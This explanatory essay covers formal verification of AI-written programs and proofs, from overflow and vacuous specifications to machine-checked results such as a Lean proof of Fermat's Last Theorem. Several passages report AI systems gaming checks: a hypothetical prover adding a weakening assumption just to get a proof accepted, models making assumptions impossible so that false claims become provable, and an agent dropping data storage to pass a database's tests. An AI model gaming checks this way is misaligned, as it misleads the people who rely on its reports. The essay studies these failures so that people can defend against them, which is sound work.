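The earlier proof that the summing loop returns the right answer treats i and s as whole numbers of unlimited size. Many programs store such numbers as 32-bit signed integers, which go up to 2,147,483,647. The sum fits when n = 65,535, where it is 2,147,450,880, but not when n = 65,536, where it is 2,147,516,416. On a system where numbers wrap around, the computer in effect subtracts 2³² from the larger sum, and the loop returns −2,147,450,880. The theorem is still true of unlimited numbers, but it doesn't cover a program that uses 32-bit integers.

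Switching the verifier to 32-bit numbers isn't enough if the arithmetic in the specification wraps around too. With n = 65,536 and the negative result above, both sides of 2s = n(n+1) equal 65,536, so the wrong answer meets the specification. The loop meets it for every n, so a sound verifier could accept a program that adds up positive numbers and returns a negative one.

A better specification keeps s as a 32-bit integer but computes 2s and n(n+1) using unbounded integers. The verifier then rejects the loop, and the programmer has to store s in a larger type, limit n or decide what should happen on overflow. An AI system whose only goal is an accepted proof could add the assumption n ≤ 65,535. Dafny and Verus would check this assumption wherever verified code calls the function, but unverified code could still pass a larger n.

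### Vacuous results

A result is vacuous if its proof is valid but the theorem places no real demand on the program. This happens when the assumptions can never all be true, or when the conclusion is true of any program. Here is a two-line example of the first kind:

```
theorem sum_correct (n s : Nat) (h : n < 0) : 2 * s = n * (n + 1) := by
  exact absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

In Lean, `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 up, so n is never below 0. The proof derives its conclusion from the impossible assumption that n is below 0, and the same argument would prove any other conclusion.

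Language models produce such statements by accident. Tolmach and Klaus cite an example from FaithformBench, Cornish and colleagues' test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The input was a deliberately wrong step, which claimed that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The model Kimina declared x to be a whole number. No whole-number power of 3 equals 5, so the assumption became impossible, which made the false claim provable. Cornish and colleagues found this kind of silent change in all the specially trained translation models they tested, and it was worst in the models that were best at translating correct statements.

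### Programs verified against almost nothing

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much a verifier's approval meant for programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in Dafny. They separate three places where verification can fail, which they call surfaces:

- **Surface A:** the verifier may reject the proof.
- **Surface B:** the verifier may accept a proof that has no connection to the specification. In Dafny, an `ensures` clause states a postcondition, which is a condition that must hold when a piece of code finishes. The test for this surface is whether at least one postcondition mentions a definition from the separate specification file.
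- **Surface C:** the proof may refer to the specification, but the specification may not capture what the user wanted.

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program with no postcondition can pass A but fails B. If the specification defines `MaxCorrect` to mean only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 can pass both A and B. It fails C, because the answer for the list 5, 3, 7 should be 7.

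In the first experiment, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a 2025 method by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. They made ten attempts at each problem. The last two columns of the table give shares of the programs that Dafny accepted.

| Problem set | Attempts | Accepted by Dafny | Had any postcondition | Postcondition mentioned the specification |
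|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The likely reason is the example in the prompt, which came from the original method. The example has no postcondition and lists the expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes while it verifies the program and tests only when the program runs. For most programs, Dafny therefore proved properties such as termination, but not that the answer was right.

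Many of the programs worked anyway. On HumanEval, 92.6 percent of attempts passed the standard tests and 77.4 percent passed a stricter set. But it would be a serious mistake to read the 99.1 percent as the share of correct programs.

A program that states a good postcondition directly, without mentioning the specification file, would fail the test in the last column, so the low figures there don't mean that all the other results were vacuous. The test would also pass a postcondition that mentions an always-true definition.

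The second experiment used Vempaty and colleagues' own system, VCG, which rejects any component that fails the test for surface B. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5 percent) failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) failed on another. These failures could have come from the specification, a faulty test, or a mistake in translating Dafny into Rust.

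Vempaty and colleagues also examined the specifications more directly on the second set. They turned each postcondition into a small program to test whether it accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones, and they compared the assumptions about inputs with a reference. The specifications were often wrong even when the programs seemed right. Of the 1,316 programs that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7 percent) passed all the checks.

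### Errors in specifications that people wrote

People make many mistakes in specifications too. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) published *CLEVER*, a set of 161 programming problems in Lean, each with a reference specification written by a person. They said that their specifications did not allow vacuous solutions. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI agents write their own specifications for these problems and try to prove each one equivalent to the reference. This audit found 80 of the 161 references arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

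In 48 of the 80 problems, the author made a mistake in expressing the idea in Lean. The most common mistake, made in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, if the specification "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest item" is written with "and", it requires every list to be non-empty, which no program can make true. In 21 problems, the author had misunderstood the description.

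Claude Opus 4.6 produced an arguably valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems (98.8 percent) in at least one of three runs, one of which allowed up to four specifications per problem. A single run with minimal instructions succeeded on 147 problems (91.3 percent). Across their own runs, GPT-5.4 reached 93.2 percent and Kimi K2.5 reached 87.0 percent. The agents themselves judged whether each specification was a defensible reading of the description, but Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgments and found them reliable.

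These results suggest that a good model can write specifications for short, clearly described functions at least as well as the people who wrote the references. They are weaker evidence about large programs, where the description omits more.

When Claude's specifications were wrong, they were usually missing a constraint. Such errors are easy to overlook because a proof can still succeed when the specification is too weak. Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. For 34 of the others, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification.

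Mathematical benchmarks have similar problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on about 10,000 Lean statements in 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checkers reported 4,833 possible defects and proved 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample or by showing that the assumptions contradicted each other. Because the versions overlap, the totals count some problems several times and can't be turned into an error rate.

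Many of the warnings were about Lean's arithmetic. With natural numbers, Lean computes 2 − 3 as 0, and it defines 2/0 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. Other defects had nothing to do with Lean's conventions:

- One statement included the inequality that a problem asked for but left out the problem's second part, which was to determine when the two sides are equal.
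- A statement in CombiBench was meant to give N as the smallest period of a repeating sequence, so it required that no number below N is a period. But shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it, so 0 counts as a period. The assumptions were therefore contradictory, and anything followed from them.
- A problem in ProverBench was already wrong in its original wording, which had swapped two variables in the solution of an equation.

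Defects like these can raise or lower a prover's score. A prover gets credit for a vacuous theorem without doing any mathematics, but it can't prove a statement that a mistranslation has made false.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published a project that took its specifications from existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all of which were already part of OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

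Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzz test has an entry point, which takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library being tested. For a library that reads XML files, it might pass the bytes to the parser as if they were a file. There are about 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes, so fuzzing can only try a tiny fraction of them.

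EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved a no-crash theorem for each of 239 entry points in a few weeks and that Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. Each theorem is that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB, rather than only on the inputs tried in testing.

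*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. OpenNET's Russian article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

OpenNET reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, that made the program write past the end of its allotted memory on certain inputs. If Claude had to patch a library before it could prove the theorem, the theorem applies to the patched version, and anyone running the old version still has the bug.

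The guarantee has other limits:

- It applies to programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors. The same library compiled for a laptop with a different processor consists of different instructions.
- Each program runs in a single thread, with all its library code built in and a fixed amount of memory. Errors that depend on several threads, on libraries loaded while the program runs or on faulty hardware are outside the theorem.
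- It covers only what the entry points can reach, so the rest of a library may still contain bugs.
- It is mainly about crashes. An image decoder that turned every picture black could satisfy it.

As with the Signal proofs, nobody has to trust the compiler or a formal model of the source language. But Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux, which both need separate testing. Keles wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has released some of the proofs, the specifications that Claude could not prove, and previously unpublished trusted components, and has invited others to check them.

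The project also included an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. To test that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time. OpenNET reports that the remaining 850 or so cases were known edge cases. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this kind of comparison for any formal model that a computer can run. It catches mistakes with little effort, though it can't prove that the model is right.

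### Do existing tests keep the author human?

A specification that comes from an existing test is harder for an AI system to tailor to what it can prove. The OSS-Fuzz tests existed before anyone attempted the proofs, so if the conversion from tests to theorems was automatic and correct, Claude could not weaken a theorem to make it provable. Claude did not prove every target, and publishing the unproved specifications lets readers see where the method failed.

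A theorem derived from tests has a human-written source only if a person wrote the tests, and it doesn't add any requirement that the tests lack. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) mentions a coding agent that made a database six times as fast by dropping the requirement to store data, and the database passed every test. A theorem derived from those tests would have covered far more inputs, but the useless database might still have satisfied it.

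Some fuzz tests do more than look for crashes. If a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original input, the theorem must include that assertion. The quality of the theorem therefore depends on how much whoever wrote the test thought to assert.

People can also write a program that generates specifications. In *lf-lean*, an earlier project by Theorem, a tool produced the correctness specifications for 1,276 translations, with no human judgment about individual cases. This saves a lot of work and makes it hard for a model to adjust a single specification. But a mistake in the generator could affect all 1,276, so people should review the generator more carefully than any one specification.

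### Two bugs in lean-zip

lean-zip, the compression program mentioned earlier, shows what can go wrong when a theorem is correct and useful but doesn't cover everything. Ten AI agents wrote the program and its proofs. One of the main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompress it, you get the original data back. On its own, this theorem would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged both times, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method.

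*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent tested a copy of lean-zip that had its theorems and documentation removed, so that the agent would not assume the code was free of bugs. The agent found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

The first bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives. A 156-byte archive can list the size of its contents as several exabytes. lean-zip used this number without comparing it to the size of the file, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. Nobody had proved any theorem about this part of the program. A specification for it could have exposed the bug, for example by requiring that a small archive never causes a huge memory request.

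The second was the error in Lean's runtime mentioned earlier, an overflow like the one in the summing loop. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. With n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and the program could write far more than that into memory. A better specification of lean-zip's own code would not have helped, because the proofs assume that the runtime is correct. A proof about the whole compiled program, like those in the Anthropic project, would have had to cover the runtime too.

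### Ways to check a specification

Several checks can expose a bad specification before anyone relies on a proof of it. The table applies three of them to the summing loop, where n is a whole number greater than or equal to 0.

| Specification | Are the assumptions impossible? | Does it accept a loop that starts with s = 1? | Does it allow two answers for the same permitted n? |
|---|---|---|---|
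| If n < 0, then 2s = n(n+1) | Yes | Yes | No, because no n is permitted |
| s ≥ n | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2s = n(n+1), with 32-bit wraparound | No | No | Yes |
| If n ≤ 1, then 2s = n(n+1) | No | No | No |
| 2s = n(n+1), with unlimited numbers | No | No | No |

To look for contradictory assumptions, the checker in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. Concern about this problem, called vacuity, is older than language models. *claimcheck* (2026), a study of whether specifications are faithful, cites a 2001 paper by Beer and colleagues on detecting vacuity in model checking, a method that examines a system's possible states.

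The second check is a mutation test, in which someone breaks the program and checks whether it still meets the specification. Starting with s = 1 makes every sum too large by 1, yet the result still satisfies s ≥ n. Mutation tests reveal only the weaknesses that the chosen changes expose, and this change doesn't expose the problem with wraparound. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) takes a related approach for storage systems in Rocq. A script checks that the specification hasn't changed and searches finished proofs for five known tricks, such as an update operation that throws the data away, but it would miss a new trick.

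A stronger approach is to prove that the specification excludes wrong programs. For the summing loop, this means proving that each n has only one acceptable answer. If s and t are both acceptable, then 2s and 2t both equal n(n+1), so s = t. This proof fails with 32-bit wraparound, because for n = 4 the specification accepts both 10 and −2,147,483,638. The proof should come with a program that meets the specification, since a specification that no program can meet also never allows two answers. Many good specifications are meant to allow several answers, such as any shortest route between two cities. For these, people can prove that the specification excludes particular errors, as DeepMind did for two old bugs in the Signal program.

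The fourth specification in the table passes all three checks, although it covers only n = 0 and n = 1. No automatic check can detect that this is too narrow unless someone has written down which inputs matter, so people still need to read the statement, including its assumptions and every definition it uses. That is far less work than reading the proof, but the 80 faulty references in CLEVER show that careful authors miss errors even in short specifications.

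People have less to read if they fix the outermost specifications and let AI write only the internal ones. *Comparator* protects a fixed theorem in Lean this way. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which keeps the contracts for a library's public functions fixed while AI fills in the internal specifications and proofs. If the internal specifications are too weak, the proof of the public contract fails, so they work much like lemmas. A false internal specification would still be dangerous if the system accepted it without proof.

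In independent restatement, a second author writes a specification from the same description, and someone tries to prove it equivalent to the first. In Sosso and colleagues' audit, this method exposed most of the faulty references, including many that proofs about programs had missed. It also revealed ambiguities that only the user can resolve. For 13 problems, the reference was sound but the agents read the description in a different, equally defensible way, often because it did not specify how to handle unusual inputs.

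Two matching specifications can still share a mistake. Sosso and colleagues found a few cases in which an agent repeated an error in the reference specification, and two in which the proof of equivalence was vacuous. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet both, so any two specifications that no program can meet count as equivalent. Comparing the specifications input by input would avoid this.

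Translating a formal statement back into ordinary language is an easier form of restatement, but it can miss contradictions. *Beyond LLM Judge* describes a theorem about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. A back-translation of the Lean statement seemed faithful to the original. A later review of the proof found that two of the statement's assumptions, each reasonable on its own, could not both be true.

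## What is lost when no person can follow the proof?

When no person can follow a proof, people can still know that the theorem is true, but they may not know why. That makes it harder to notice a wrong specification, repair the proof after a change or use its ideas elsewhere. The loss is small if someone already understood the main strategy. If an AI system invented the strategy, specialists may need weeks to work it out.

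### Checking without understanding

People could check proofs without understanding them long before AI wrote any. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls his first months as a graduate student in 1985. His adviser, Michael Sipser, asked him to read Johan Håstad's handwritten proof of the switching lemma, a result about simple circuits. After many hours, Fortnow had checked every step. Sipser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow had nothing to say. He understood the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

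A kernel checks steps as Fortnow did, only more reliably. The summing loop shows what a person who chose the invariant would know as well. The formula 2s = i(i+1) has a simple reason behind it, which is that s holds the sum of the numbers from 1 to i. Suppose a programmer now rewrites the loop to count down:

```
i := n
s := 0
while i > 0:
    s := s + i
    i := i - 1
```

The specification is the same, but the old invariant fails at the start for any n above 0, because s is 0 and i is n. Someone who knows the reason can repair the proof. In the new loop, s holds the sum of the numbers from i+1 to n, which is the whole sum minus the part up to i. The new invariant is therefore

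2s = n(n+1) − i(i+1) and i ≥ 0.

Someone who has only the old formula must search for a new one. The reason the old formula worked also applies to a loop that adds squares, where the formula itself fails.

Choosing an invariant can also expose a gap in the specification. The invariant i ≤ n requires 0 ≤ n at the start of the original loop, so whoever writes it down has to ask what should happen when n is −3. The program returns 0 in that case, although n(n+1) is 6. People still miss such gaps, as the faulty reference specifications in CLEVER showed.

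In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes research on how people understand programs will also help with proofs. His doctoral work in the 1980s analysed what programmers said aloud while maintaining software.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Solutions do exist when n is 2, such as 3² + 4² = 5².

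Andrew Wiles published the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and its strategy fits in a few sentences. Any solution to Fermat's equation could be used to build a particular elliptic curve, a type of curve defined by a cubic equation. Earlier mathematicians had shown that this curve would lack a property called modularity. Wiles proved that all elliptic curves of the relevant kind have the property, so no solution can exist. Claude followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of this argument.

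Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run that began on 7 August and took 11 days. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as many as mathlib has. They proved 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The platform helped them choose what to prove next, and plain-language descriptions of each theorem helped them find earlier results. Tianyi Peng of Anthropic gave them only occasional instructions, such as to finish one of Mazur's theorems soon.

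The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no `sorry`. A comparison program confirmed that its statement matches mathlib's statement of the theorem.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalise the same theorem since 2024, on a five-year, £1 million grant. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he compiled Claude's code and ran the standard checking tool on it. Because people had recently found errors in Lean's kernel, he also looked for signs of cheating. He had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and the roughly 100 lines it found defined a convenience tactic. Buzzard concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely.

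He also wrote that the formalisation "adds nothing" to the early literature on the proof, which it follows faithfully. He had already put the chance that Wiles was right at 99.9 percent. He was impressed instead that AI had formalised thousands of pages of mathematics in 11 days, which suggests that mathematicians could soon have new research formalised as they produce it. He told Anthropic that such AI-written formalisations are now robust enough to build on.

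Nobody is likely to read all 13 million lines of Lean code, but little understanding is lost, because humans devised the strategy and number theorists can still read about it in the published papers. Claude supplied the details, some of which fill gaps that the papers leave to the reader. The code may be the only full account of those details.

### Strategies that came from AI

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on it. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI formalised the result in Lean. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) write in *After Math* that the announcement started a debate about how much people and machines had each contributed.

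Human ideas were important in closely related work. Hours earlier, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had released AI-assisted proofs of blowup under a smooth force for several other fluid equations, building on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster explained the key ideas by phone to the mathematician Terence Tao, and Tao (2026) outlined the approach in a few sentences. It repeatedly adds a small, localised, high-frequency ripple to an existing flow. The flow amplifies each ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and the next one then starts to grow. The ripples have almost no effect on the slower motion that amplifies them.

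VP ≠ VNP, from November 2026, is a clearer case of a strategy that AI found. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n grid, both combine the same n! products, but the permanent adds them all and the determinant subtracts half of them. When n = 20, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but a shortcut computes the determinant in roughly n³ steps, or 8,000. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut built from additions and multiplications.

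Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released its own less than four hours later. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that for large n the permanent needs at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

additions and multiplications, where c is a positive constant. This eventually exceeds any fixed power nᵏ. With logarithms to base 2, nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), and c(log n)^(4/3) is larger than k log n once (log n)^(1/3) is larger than k/c.

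Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that an internal Claude model found the proof and wrote both the 70-page paper and the Lean version. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. No human mathematician had checked the proof when it came out.

Fortnow published an outline the next day. The proof uses a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a tool from algebraic complexity, to split the problem into two cases, then resolves one with a rank argument and the other with diagonalisation. Diagonalisation constructs something that differs from every item on a list. For example, given a list of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, you can construct a sequence that isn't on the list by making it differ from the first sequence in the first digit, from the second in the second digit, and so on.

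Researchers had long tried to separate the permanent from the determinant with algebraic geometry, but Anthropic's proof uses almost none. Fortnow could not say what this means for their programme. He did say that he saw no technique in the new proof that would settle P versus NP, the most famous problem in the field.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, was more tentative. From what little he understood, both proofs did some highly non-trivial "compression" and ended with a diagonalisation. He could see why this should avoid one known barrier to such proofs, but he couldn't yet explain how they avoid another. He thought the two proofs looked similar, whereas 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, described their routes as different. At that point, experts could name the main techniques but not explain how they fitted together.

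### From a first reading to a talk

Specialists got further with the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in October. The conjecture is about equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed large prime. Even if some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1 percent is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

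Aaronson (2026) describes in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* how his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, studied the proof. She had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the first night, she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Important claims were scattered across it, so she had OpenAI's model Astra combine them into clear statements. She called the central construction, a new type of code, "alien craziness".

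By the end of the month, she had studied the proof with colleagues including Håstad and Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and had given two whiteboard talks on it. She now had a name for the code, "Hadamard with a noise test", and could sketch how it fits into the argument and why it works. She had also found smaller ideas that were interesting in their own right, including a simple quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one.

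This is good evidence that people can recover a strategy that AI invented. But several leading experts needed weeks to do so for one proof, and OpenAI had released hundreds of results on the same day. Aaronson reports that the model averaged about three hours of heavy computation per solved problem.

Anthropic handled its results on two other problems differently. It offered to pay Virginia Williams and Josh Alman to write up the solutions before publication. Readers then had, from the start, an account that people had already worked through, though Aaronson points out that a private company chose who would write it.

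On 20 November 2026, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao ranked three new results, all with Lean proofs, by how "digested" they were.

| Result | Explanation available on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Blowup without an outside force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction | A paper that people can read |
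| Blowup without an outside force for Navier–Stokes | A paper with a broadly clear strategy that still needs proper writing |
| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | No paper, only an enormous Lean proof |

The second proof takes an approach that specialists had expected. It uses a computer to find an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies nearby. People on a Lean forum were still trying to extract the third proof's strategy from its code. They had only a first impression that it draws on the full power of the modern Langlands program, a broad theory that connects number theory with other fields.

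### Length, upkeep and repair

The length of a formal proof is a poor measure of how hard its ideas are. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP has about 73,000 lines of Lean, and 新智元 reports about 440,000 for OpenAI's. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step so obvious that he had left it out of an earlier post. The step is that if a computer can evaluate a formula quickly, it can also quickly evaluate a few simple combinations of it. Proving this in Lean is very complicated. A reader of the formal proof could spend most of their time on steps like this.

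Compressing a proof can remove such clutter, but the shortest proof is not always the most informative. The longer of the two earlier proofs of 0 + n = n uses induction and shows why the equation holds, while the shorter one explains nothing.

People can also simplify the argument itself. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did this with an AI-generated algorithm for connecting a network using links with the smallest total weight. Aaronson quotes them as saying that AI generated the main ideas, and that they verified the result, then worked to simplify and clarify it.

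About 7 percent of the lines in the Fermat code, not counting boilerplate, are left over from the agents' failed early attempts, and a reader doesn't need them. Buzzard found that the whole proof takes nearly twenty times as long as mathlib to compile on a machine with 96 processor cores, so testing a change can be slow.

None of this code can enter mathlib at present. The library doesn't accept reviews by AI, and human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written submissions, most of which are poor. More than 600 submissions were already waiting for review. When Lean changes, mathlib's maintainers adapt the proofs in the library, but not code outside it. According to Fortnow, early versions of Lean often broke older proofs, and people constantly had to update the libraries. A kernel can still check an exported copy of an old proof, but anyone who wants to extend the proof needs code that works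 with current definitions.

AI can do some of this repair work. In May 2025, Chris Birkbeck wrote in the *Zulip Chat Archive* that ChatGPT and Gemini kept returning broken Lean code when he wanted a simple clean-up. By 2026, agents had ported CompCert to Lean. Such a port is harder than most updates, so agents can probably now repair many proofs that no person understands.

### Explanations written by AI

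AI can also explain proofs. Fortnow had Claude rewrite the Unique Games proof. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch considered the result better written than OpenAI's paper (*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic published a written walk-through with its Fermat proof.

A kernel checks the formal proof but not the written explanation, so the two may differ. Gasarch cites a paper by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, who argue that a Lean formalisation does not correspond to the written proof it accompanies. A reader could then learn a flawed argument for a true theorem.

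Buzzard came across such a mistake in July 2026. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he describes how he had two language models write an exposition of some classic papers. He read it without noticing anything wrong, then gave it to a company building a formalisation tool, which found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. The models had described a standard construction incorrectly. Formalising an explanation can catch errors that an expert misses, but most readers will not formalise what they read.

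### Is a checked proof enough?

For some purposes, a machine-checked proof is enough even if no person has followed it. A colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a question that Alexander Grothendieck had asked 60 years earlier. Buzzard refused to read it and requested a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. In under five minutes, he confirmed that the statement used only mathlib's definitions, that it said what it should and that the proof compiled. Software users often need even less. Someone who opens a file with one of the libraries in the Anthropic and Theorem project can benefit from the no-crash guarantee without knowing why it holds.

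Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that a proof no one can follow misses the point of academic mathematics, which is understanding. He says that without understanding, people cannot work out which questions would help them. Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and her solution opened up work he could contribute to. In his view, an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". Tao (2026) made a similar point about Navier–Stokes five days before OpenAI's announcement. He said that knowing whether the equations can blow up would not radically change weather forecasting. The problem was valuable because work on it could lead to further advances, and an AI-generated solution might spoil it for that purpose.

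The best reply is that mathematicians have always used theorems whose proofs they could not follow. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result of his field, and trusted its authors and other readers. A checked proof is a better reason for confidence than trust. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* adds that checked proofs let mathematicians build on results by people they don't know. An explanation can also come later, as when Irit Dinur found a simpler proof of the PCP theorem.

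But somebody has to want to produce that explanation, and Cohn notes that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Arpan Sadhukhan fears that brilliant results will pile up while fewer people are motivated or able to understand them. Braverman, in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), objects to asking only what will happen to mathematics, because the question treats mathematicians as spectators. Anthropic does not think formal proofs should replace readable ones, although it expects that formal proofs may be the only practical way to keep up with AI-generated results.

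Defenders of checked proofs also reply that, in engineering, nobody needs to understand an old proof if AI can write a new one after every change. The Next Web estimates that even the Fermat run would have cost only about $300,000 at Anthropic's list prices, and most programs need far shorter proofs. Writing a new proof works well when the new program is correct and the specification stays the same. But if the search fails, engineers have to find out whether the program is wrong or the search missed a proof. Someone who knows what s is supposed to hold can settle this in a minute for the loop that counts down.

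## Can proofs let people rely on an AI system they do not trust?

Proofs can let people rely on an untrusted AI system's output if a formal specification covers everything they need from that output. The system has to supply a proof with each output, and people use the output only if a checker accepts the proof. They have to trust the checker, the specification and any formal model the specification refers to, but not the system's motives or skill. In 1997, proof-carrying code applied this idea to programs from untrusted sources.

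An accepted proof doesn't make the AI system trustworthy. The same system could supply a correct program with a valid proof and then give bad advice in ordinary language, with no proof to check.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed to extend such checks from programs to an AI system's effects on the physical world. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

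- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes, with a proof that others can check, that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose an untrusted AI system designs the controller for a pump that fills a 100-litre water tank. In the world model, the pump adds at most 5 litres a minute when it is on, and no water enters when it is off. The safety specification is that the tank never holds more than 100 litres. The proposed controller checks the tank once a minute and runs the pump for the next minute only if the tank holds 95 litres or less.

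It also supplies the invariant that the tank holds at most 100 litres. If the tank holds 95 litres or less, a minute of pumping brings it to at most 100. If it holds more than 95, the pump stays off and the level can't rise. A tank that starts with at most 100 litres therefore never overflows in the model, and nobody needs to know why the AI system chose 95.

Specifications for real systems may have to include probabilities. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing.

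### What "yes" and "no proof found" mean

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) addresses how much the quality of the AI system matters in such an arrangement, with a result called Proposer Independence. Suppose a program receives a mathematical statement, and an AI system proposes up to 1,000 proofs of it. A sound checker tests each one. The program returns "yes" as soon as the checker accepts a proof, and "no proof found" if all 1,000 fail.

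A "yes" is always correct, because the checker has accepted a particular proof. "No proof found" means only that 1,000 attempts failed, and attempt 1,001 might have succeeded. A better AI system or a higher limit will find more proofs, but some wrong answers will always remain. Kang and Kim prove this by contradiction:

1. Suppose the program wrongly answers "no proof found" for only a finite number of provable statements, say three.
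2. Someone could put those three statements on a list and write a new program that answers "yes" for anything on the list and runs the old program for everything else.
3. The new program would correctly decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof.
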